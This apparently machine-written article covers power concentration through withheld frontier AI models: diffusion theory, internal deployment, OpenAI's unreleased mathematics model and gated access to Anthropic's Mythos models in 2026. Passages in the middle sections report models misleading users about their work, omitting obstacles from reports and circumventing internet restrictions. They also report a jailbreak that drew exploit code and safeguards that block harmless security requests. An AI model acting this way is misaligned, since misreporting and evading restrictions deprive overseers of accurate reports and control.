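# Power concentration through frontier AI capabilities that stay in few hands

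## How technology usually spreads, and what it means for a capability not to

Power concentration through artificial intelligence is the accumulation of economic, political or military advantage by the few organisations that control the most capable AI systems. These systems, called frontier models, are at or near the highest general capability of their time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, identifies only a handful of companies that can afford the data and hardware to build them, among them OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and only a few states that have such companies, such as the United States and China. Developers have mostly sold access to their models to anyone who wanted it. A developer can also keep a model for its own staff, or offer it only to customers and governments it chooses, as some did in 2026.

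Historians of technology have mostly found that an invention changes society only once many people use it, and that this takes a long time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply that finding to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, can transform society and still take decades to do so. Their account fits tools that developers sell widely, but it is less clear what it implies for tools that developers keep to themselves.

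### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor use four terms to describe how AI moves from the laboratory into society. Invention is the development of a new AI method, such as the large language model. Innovation is building products on that method. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it may require changes to firms, laws and social norms. In an example from a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. Adoption would be one firm's decision to buy it.

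Different obstacles slow each stage, and at the stage of invention they lie in research itself. Researchers herd around popular ideas, which led the field to sideline neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Hardware and training costs also slow methods down. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a newer obstacle, the industry's shift away from sharing its research openly. This secrecy slows the field as a whole, but it can also help the developer who holds the secret stay ahead.

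Innovation is slowed by what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap, where a system can do a task impressively but still fail too often for anyone to build a dependable product on it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But the process took over two decades, because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last. Much of the working knowledge inside organisations is also unwritten, and developers have to learn it sector by sector.

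People adopt a technology only as fast as they change their habits. In August 2024, according to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier helped compile about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They illustrate why with a program for predicting sepsis sold by Epic, a health-software company. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

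Observers disagree about how fast AI is passing through these stages. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, reported that 40 percent of US employees use AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023, and that AI reached adoption rates in two years that took the internet about five. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures count anyone who uses a tool at all, regardless of how long they use it or for what. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews both positions and adds an argument, from those who think adoption is fast, that future AI systems might remove obstacles to their own adoption by learning on the job and adapting to each workplace.

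Both camps are arguing about tools that are for sale. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, match each stage of a technology's development and spread to a measure: benchmarks for methods, trials of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage. A capability with a single user would not appear in adoption surveys, and might take years to show up in economic statistics, if it ever did.

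### Why electric factories took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example, electrification, comes from the economist Paul David. Edison introduced his lamp in 1879 and opened central generating stations in New York and London in 1881. According to David (1990), electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories around 1900, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, reports that David put the share of residences with electric lighting at the turn of the century at 3 percent.

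Any factory owner with the money could buy an electric motor, but many who did gained little. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau's blog summary of David's work, explains that these owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the same building and arrangement of machines. The gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the floor around the flow of production. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that factories also had to give workers more autonomy, which required different hiring and training, and that they could learn what worked only by experimenting.

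David (2000) argued in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a general-purpose technology needs new facilities and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, laws and habits, and that putting these in place "typically requires decades, rather than years". Economists were puzzling at the time over why computers had done so little for productivity.

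### Deployment, capability and power

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on a premise they take from this picture, that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deploying systems in the world rather than from developing them. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society, with many points at which people and institutions can intervene. A sudden jump in capability therefore need not produce a sudden jump in effects. They also argue that an AI system could not shorten the chain by improving its own design, because many of the limits on its power lie outside it.

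The argument depends on distinguishing capability from power. Capability is what a system can do, whoever runs it. Power, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is the ability to modify one's environment, and in a contest it also includes the ability to get one's way against others. Narayanan and Kapoor think that talk of "superintelligence" blurs the two. They divide the usual fear into two steps, in which rising capability gives AI systems more power and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would try to prevent the first step through audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a capable system may access. As evidence that capability and power differ, they cite humans, who have changed little biologically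 since ancient times but have become enormously more powerful through their tools.

The same distinction applies to the model's owner. When training ends, a developer has a new capability but has changed nothing outside its own data centre. It gains power when its staff use the model for something that matters to other people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon and find that hardly anyone uses it. They use the distinction to show that diffusion lags behind deployment. But a developer that runs a model only internally has also deployed it, and doesn't have to wait for the public to adopt it. So even if effects come from deployment, they can come quickly, at least for some uses.

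They concede part of this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight Institute that answers the journalist Derek Thompson. They write that only their labour-market forecast depends on slow diffusion, and they grant that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. They rely on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm, to counter misuse, and they reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who obtains a capability. Their original essay does not cover military AI.

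### Use, access and knowledge

Factories took decades to gain from electric motors, even though owners could get them and engineers knew how to make them. The delay was in using them effectively. A technology can also fail to spread because people cannot get it or do not know how to build it, and these problems need not occur together.

People can be slow to start using a technology they already have access to. Narayanan and Kapoor found that almost a year after "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

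Access to a technology can spread while the knowledge of how to build it does not. Almost none of ChatGPT's vast number of users could build a system like it. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that companies that promise to "democratise" AI mean wide usage, while control and design remain with them. It quotes an early OpenAI statement that everyone should benefit from AI once it is built, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science".

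Knowledge of a technology can spread even while access to it is restricted. The US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code of the RSA encryption algorithm on T-shirts, so anyone could read the method while the law still restricted the software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that controls on nuclear weapons have held up better because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain even for someone who knows the physics.

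A withheld capability is one that only its developer, or people chosen by the developer or a government, can use. Withholding blocks access to the capability but does much less to stop knowledge of how to build it from spreading. A rival who understands the method and has the computing power can build an equivalent without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is the normal situation in AI, where the core techniques are well known and there is no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

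Few technologies stay with their first owner for good, but the fear that a capability will "never diffuse" requires only that rivals don't get it before the holder has used the advantage. The lead time is the period between the first holder gaining a capability and a rival gaining an equivalent one. It must be longer than the time the holder needs to turn the capability into something that outlasts the lead, such as money, territory, a market or a better successor model.

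Suppose a firm has a model that predicts prices better than anyone else's, and its rivals will match it in six months. If the firm can trade on the predictions in the first week, its rivals will catch up too late to affect that contest. If it must first spend three years reorganising itself around the model, as factory owners did around the electric motor, its rivals will catch up before it can benefit from the lead. Access by the public matters much less than access by competitors. Ten million consumers could receive the same tool a year later without taking back any of the firm's profits, while one competitor with an equivalent model could end the advantage before the public had heard of it.

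### The worry in five premises

Thompson (2026) writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that if AI systems become able to build better AI systems, the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage in wealth and global power. The same reasoning can apply to a company or a faction inside a government. It depends on five premises and fails if any of them is false.

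1. A capability useful in a contest exists. The contest has to be one in which a party gains by being ahead of others, so a model that writes tidy minutes does not qualify, whereas one that finds unknown flaws in an adversary's software might. "Why a relative lead can matter more than total gains in a contest" works out the condition, and "Stockpiles of software vulnerabilities found by AI" tries it on a real candidate.

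2. Few hold it. High training costs already keep the number of builders small, but builders usually sell what they build, and the premise needs them to hold something back. The test comes in "How a developer keeps a capability inside the company" and "Access for governments and chosen clients only".

3. It pays off without wide adoption. A small staff must be able to profit from the capability without the long reorganisation that delayed the electric factory, and without millions of customers. "Secret trading algorithms as an edge that pays without spreading" examines an industry that has worked this way for years.

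4. The lead lasts long enough, which means longer than the holder needs to cash it in. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between frontier models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. "How long secret technological monopolies have lasted" supplies the historical record and "How quickly rivals and open-weight models catch up" the present one. "When the withheld capability is AI research itself" deals with the possibility that a lead renews itself.

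5. Nobody can counter it. Rivals, courts, legislatures and the holder's own employees must all lack the means to blunt the advantage or to force the holder to share it. "How exclusive access could let a small group take power", "Whether antitrust law and compelled access can force sharing" and "What the normal-technology account offers in reply" each take up part of this premise.

Even if all five hold, they establish only an advantage that others cannot undo in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophe, points out that concentration alone proves neither catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims either must also explain how the holder's influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

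## How a developer keeps a capability inside the company

A frontier model passes through several stages between training and public release, and its developer can stop it at any of them. The company's own staff use it first. Testers, some from outside the company, then look for dangerous abilities and for behaviour that breaks the developer's rules. In a partner preview, the developer gives a few chosen organisations early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview (see the next section). In a restricted release, only approved customers can buy access. After a full release, anyone who pays can use the model.

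A developer can sell one version of a model to everyone while restricting access to another. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which any customer can buy, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards around cybersecurity and biology. Both versions have the same price, but Anthropic sells Mythos mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes.

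A developer can keep control of a model even after a full release by keeping its weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. TecAdmin lists eight models that four companies released in November, and customers can download none of them. Keeping the weights also lets a developer withdraw a model. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, despite complaints from users who prefer it to newer versions.

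### What staff can do that customers cannot

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer a wider definition that includes any model a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining its own infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. Both definitions cover a withheld capability, but the wider one also covers an advantage that can survive release, because the developer can use the model in places that customers cannot reach.

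A developer's staff may have a version of its model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one on sale. They can connect it to the company's own code and training systems, retrain it, use it to build its successor, and run it on a hard problem for as long as the company thinks the answer is worth the computing power. Stix and colleagues expect the most valuable use to be automating the work of AI researchers.

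They had little direct evidence for any of this in April 2025. They quote the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, which concluded that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments", and they found no public evidence on whether companies check internal models less carefully than the ones they sell. Much of their paper is therefore a forecast, including the prediction that companies will keep more of their best systems entirely in-house, possibly for as long as those systems are in use.

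Companies have disclosed a little more since then. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statements that its staff used the Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development and that, by the company's own estimate, Mythos Preview made staff four times as productive on average. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run for Codex itself.

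### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

In autumn 2026 OpenAI described in unusual detail a model that the public could not use. It had done something similar in August, when its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Customers got that model soon afterwards, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September.

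Its successor has stayed inside the company for longer. NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?* reports that OpenAI began training a model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra on 28 August. Within days, while training continued, the company had about 10,000 coordinated copies of it working on several famous open problems. After 88 hours they had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the smooth motion of a fluid can break down in a finite time. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The copies wrote about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) across all the problems. That much output would cost a customer $12 million at the $40 per million tokens that OpenAI now charges for GPT-6.2 Astra.

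The larger release came on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a public collection of new results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that this time nearly every result came from one copy of the model answering one prompt, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service OpenAI already sells. A customer with access to the model could probably have produced many of the results at modest cost.

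Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three of its model's manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. About 42 percent of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but worries about the proofs that no computer has checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without those problems or access to the model, outsiders have to judge its strength from results that OpenAI selected.

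OpenAI wrote in October that it was working to release the model responsibly, but on 29 November Infobae still described it as unreleased. On 26 October the company reported that an unreleased model had proved part of another of the seven prize problems, which concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use that theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists, convened by OpenAI, accepted the result on 10 November and published the Lean code. The 1,147-page written proof remained private, and nobody had given a reason. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians who met in London in late October complained about this kind of secrecy.

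These results show how a company can share what a model produces while keeping the model to itself. OpenAI chose which problems to attempt and when to announce the answers. A company has little reason to hide a proof in pure mathematics, since most of the reward is the credit. But a developer could use a private model in the same way on questions whose answers are worth more unpublished, such as how to break a rival's encryption.

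### Why developers hold models back, and for how long

Developers withhold models for several reasons, some of which last longer than others. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developer and users intend, and a failure is usually a problem with one version. The main example from 2026 is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to launch in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that it wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own. But it sometimes gave users a misleading account of what it had done. It also continued tasks without checking with the user, and used outside tools when doing so could be risky. OpenAI confirmed in late September that it had dropped the launch and, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, gave no new date.

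Digital Trends reports that OpenAI hoped to reuse the shelved model's base model, the network before later training shapes its behaviour, for future GPT-6 models. OpenAI also went on selling cheaper models in the same series, and dates GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra to 26 October. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after it had held back the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If Astra grew out of the shelved model, that model's abilities reached customers only a few weeks later than OpenAI had planned.

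A company sets its own alignment standard for releasing a model, so it partly controls how long an alignment failure delays release. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. This does not show that OpenAI lowered its standard, because the new models may differ a great deal from GPT-6.1 Astra in how often and how badly they mislead users.

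Safety problems can also interrupt internal work. In September OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after one of them got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Bloomberg reports that the company resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

The danger of misuse lasts longer as a reason to hold a model back, because a model that can break into computer systems does not lose that ability with age. But developers can build better safeguards, defenders can repair the weaknesses the model would exploit, and once a rival sells an equivalent, there is much less point in withholding it. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and released it anyway, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. OpenAI also disclosed in its safety report that the new models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and that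 it had adjusted their refusals in response.

Limited computing power is a more ordinary reason to keep a model inside the company. Customers and researchers compete for the same chips, and OpenAI explained that retiring GPT-5.6 "frees up compute" for more capable models. The shortage eases for any one model as companies build data centres and find cheaper ways to run it, but returns with the next, larger model. The mathematics results suggest that cost alone does not explain why the newest model is still inside, since an average result needed so little computing, although serving millions of people takes far more computing than answering 4,000 questions.

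A developer may also fear distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Withholding the model prevents this because rivals cannot query it. The worry fades once competitors catch up, but it always applies to the newest model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stronger protections against distillation. For the mathematics model, it published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, which give competitors less to copy than the full reasoning would, though OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

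Of the reasons to keep a model inside the company, the value of using it oneself is the least likely to lapse, and it grows with the model's lead over whatever is on sale. Stix and colleagues argue that this could lead companies to cut back on outside releases, because the company furthest ahead could use its models to extend its lead. So far commercial pressure has favored release, since selling access brings in money for chips and customers can leave for a competitor. In November 2026 the three largest American developers all released new flagship models within ten days. Companies have not generally retreated from the market, but OpenAI's mathematics model shows that a company can sell its second-best model while it uses the best one.

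Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these reasons applies. A company that says it is "working to responsibly release" a model could be fixing a safety problem, waiting for chips, or in no hurry to release a model it finds useful.

### How secrets get out

Knowledge about a withheld model can leak in several ways, and even the least informative leak, the news that something is possible, can help a competitor, as the Navier–Stokes episode shows. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* how Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year before a breakthrough on 15 August. Word spread among mathematicians. OpenAI says it heard on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved, and that this helped prompt it to start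 its agents on the work. Four days later it had its own proof. The rumour was useful to OpenAI because it already had a model strong enough to act on it.

Buckmaster suspected that more than a rumour had reached OpenAI. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, and he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but it did not answer his question about training. Infobae reports that OpenAI has denied using their data or ideas. Whatever happened in this case, people who use a developer's tools put their unfinished work on its servers and see none of the developer's own unfinished work.

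Employees who leave can take useful knowledge to a competitor without copying any files. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison wrote in 2025 that people at a frontier lab usually know where its capabilities stand "months before anyone else". Former employees also remember which methods worked and which expensive attempts failed, and that can save a competitor a lot of time. Employers can forbid them to share trade secrets, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor.

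Companies also reveal information about their methods when they announce a success. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI kept the model's architecture and costs private, but its researchers discussed other details in public, which The Decoder collected in *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The model was general rather than specialized in mathematics, it relied on new reinforcement learning methods and long computation for each answer, and the same training system had helped produce ChatGPT Agent. From this, a competitor could tell which line of research to pursue. By the time it released 722 AI-written math papers in 2026, OpenAI had advisers who urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results. It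 published estimates of the computing power, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it withheld the prompts and the model's name.

Charnock and colleagues warn that even routine safety disclosures can help competitors. Details of how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or a new training run long before any release. The researchers suggest giving such details to regulators or auditors in confidence and publishing only summaries.

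Theft of the weights would end a developer's lead most abruptly. A former employee or a published result can help a rival build an equivalent model, but the rival still has to train it. Someone who copies the weights needs only enough chips to run the model. Charnock and colleagues count theft among the risks of internal deployment, and want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use their internal models. To profit from a model in-house, a company has to give people and automated agents access to it, and each of them is another possible route for a thief. Copying also leaves the original file in place, so the company might not discover the theft until it noticed similarities in a competitor's model.

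## Access for governments and chosen clients only

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that these organisations would use the model to repair weaknesses in their own systems, and that it did not plan to offer it to the public. This kind of gated access falls between keeping a model for a company's own staff and selling it to everyone. Only approved users can run the model, or run it without its usual restrictions.

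### From Project Glasswing to GPT-5.6

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. On 7 April it named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million received. Many partners had already been working with the model for several weeks.

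Anthropic soon wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. The White House opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 29 April described in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). One reason was security. The other was that officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and, according to The Decoder, feared that extra users would limit access for the government, itself a customer. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply: "Compute is not a constraint".

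The programme first expanded on 2 June. After several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The White House had reportedly opposed an expansion half that size. The new members worked in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

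President Trump signed an executive order on the same day. He had called off a signing in May, reportedly after technology executives pushed back, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final version as narrower. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests to help decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to any other trusted partner, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The government therefore gets access first, chosen clients second and the public last. The order rules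 out mandatory licensing and gives agencies 60 days to design the scheme.

On 9 June Anthropic opened a version of its next model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with lighter safeguards, as was the case with the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests about hacking or biology. Claude then passed those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. ITPro reported that at first only organisations that already had Mythos Preview could use Mythos 5.

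Both models were offline three days later. On the evening of 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from them, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every user of both models to be sure of complying, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

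The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that this showed nothing new, because in its own tests less capable models such as GPT-5.5 found the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

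Mythos 5, the less restricted version, returned first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could release the model to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. According to GovCon Wire, these were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its controls. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government evaluators and a share of Anthropic's computing power.

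OpenAI was preparing its own release during these talks. On 26 June, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it announced that the release would start with a small group of partners because the government had asked for this. The Stack cites a Bloomberg count of 20 partners. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation, while *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes them as government-approved. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* dates the public release to 9 July. OpenAI accepted the limit about five weeks before the agencies' deadline for designing the voluntary scheme.

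### The autumn releases

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with selected organisations on 3 September and promising it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The company had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

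Anthropic meanwhile widened access. In August it began offering Mythos 5's security functions through its cybersecurity partners' products (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). On 6 October it opened a three-tier application process.

| Model | Who had access | Who decided, and on what grounds | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
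| Claude Mythos Preview | 11 partners and over 40 other organisations from 7 April; about 150 more from 2 June | Anthropic, by the importance of an organisation's software; the White House opposed an earlier expansion | Anthropic never opened it to the public |
| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone from 9 June; nobody from 12 June; everyone again from 1 July | The US government, because of a reported jailbreak | 19 days |
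| Claude Mythos 5 | Members of Project Glasswing from 9 June; nobody from 12 June; approved US organisations from 26 June | Anthropic and the US government, which put US critical infrastructure first | Two weeks offline for approved US organisations, longer for foreign members; gated throughout |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 partners from 26 June; everyone from 9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request; it called them "trusted partners" | 13 days |
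| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations from 3 September, then paying users; a few testers for the full cyber functions | OpenAI, which rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity | Days for the general version, longer for the cyber functions |
| Gemini 4 Argon | A restricted group at first | Google | Began on 30 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Verified individuals and organisations, in three tiers | Anthropic, by credentials; the US government helps review the top tier | Began on 6 October for version 5.1; still in force in early December |

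### One model in two versions

General versions reached the public quickly. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 13 days. Anthropic had made wider access depend on building sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and a developer can release a model once that work is done. Developers limited the versions with fewer safeguards to selected users because the models' hacking ability is useful in some people's hands and dangerous in others', so access depends on who the user is.

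The two versions differ most for people who do security work. VKTR reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, so most customers would rarely notice them. But Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as a precaution, and its product head, Dianne Penn, told Axios that some legitimate security work would go to the older model. The classifier Anthropic added in June flags harmless requests even more often, and CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 harder to use for defence. The export-control episode left ordinary defenders with a weaker tool than they had on 9 June, while approved organisations got Mythos 5 back.

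Access to biology capabilities is restricted in a similar way, with separate permissions. VKTR reports that Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber protections.

Anthropic greatly widened access for security work during 2026. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. An independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each, and they must supply evidence of their security work. Specialized Access, the highest level, covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic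 moved the members of Project Glasswing into this level.

By December, few competent defenders were completely shut out of Mythos, but permission to use its most dangerous functions remained scarce. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier, so American officials help decide whether a French grid operator, for example, can use that tier to test its own network.

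### What a chosen client gains

An approved organisation can repair its software before attackers have a comparable tool. By early June the first members of Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview. An excluded company still benefits when its suppliers are members, because it receives their repairs through ordinary updates. But those updates don't fix software the company wrote itself, which may be just as old and badly checked.

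Security companies can also sell what they do with the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes vendors rushing to add frontier AI to their products, and organisations that spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. In June, Axios still considered it unclear whether companies with access would build products that others could not match. Anthropic has since required separate approval for each service or product a firm sells using the model, so competitors without approval cannot offer the same service. The firm's customers may not prompt the model directly.

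The entry requirements favour established firms. To get Red Team Access, a testing company can show a formal accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these must have been in business for at least a year and employ two testers with recognised certificates. These are sensible ways to keep out criminals using shell companies, but they also mean that a new firm may need a record of finding flaws before it can use the best tool for that work.

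Partners who used Mythos Preview before April knew what it could do while other companies were still planning around weaker models, and could start hiring and setting money aside for repairs. Large clients are also helping to shape the test by which officials might pull a later model off the market. After the June episode, Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, partly to give governments an agreed standard for when to act.

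Access also lets clients keep pace with each other. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all joined Project Glasswing, so Mythos Preview gave none of the three an advantage over the other two. The programme gave its members an advantage over outsiders, and gave Anthropic influence over every member.

Foreign clients lose more than American ones when the US government changes its policy on access. Every member lost Mythos 5 on 12 June. By 30 June approved US organisations had it back, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to international partners. A foreign company that meets every technical requirement can still lose a tool overnight because of a decision its own government has no vote in. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now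 need a way to check their users' nationality.

### Which governments have access

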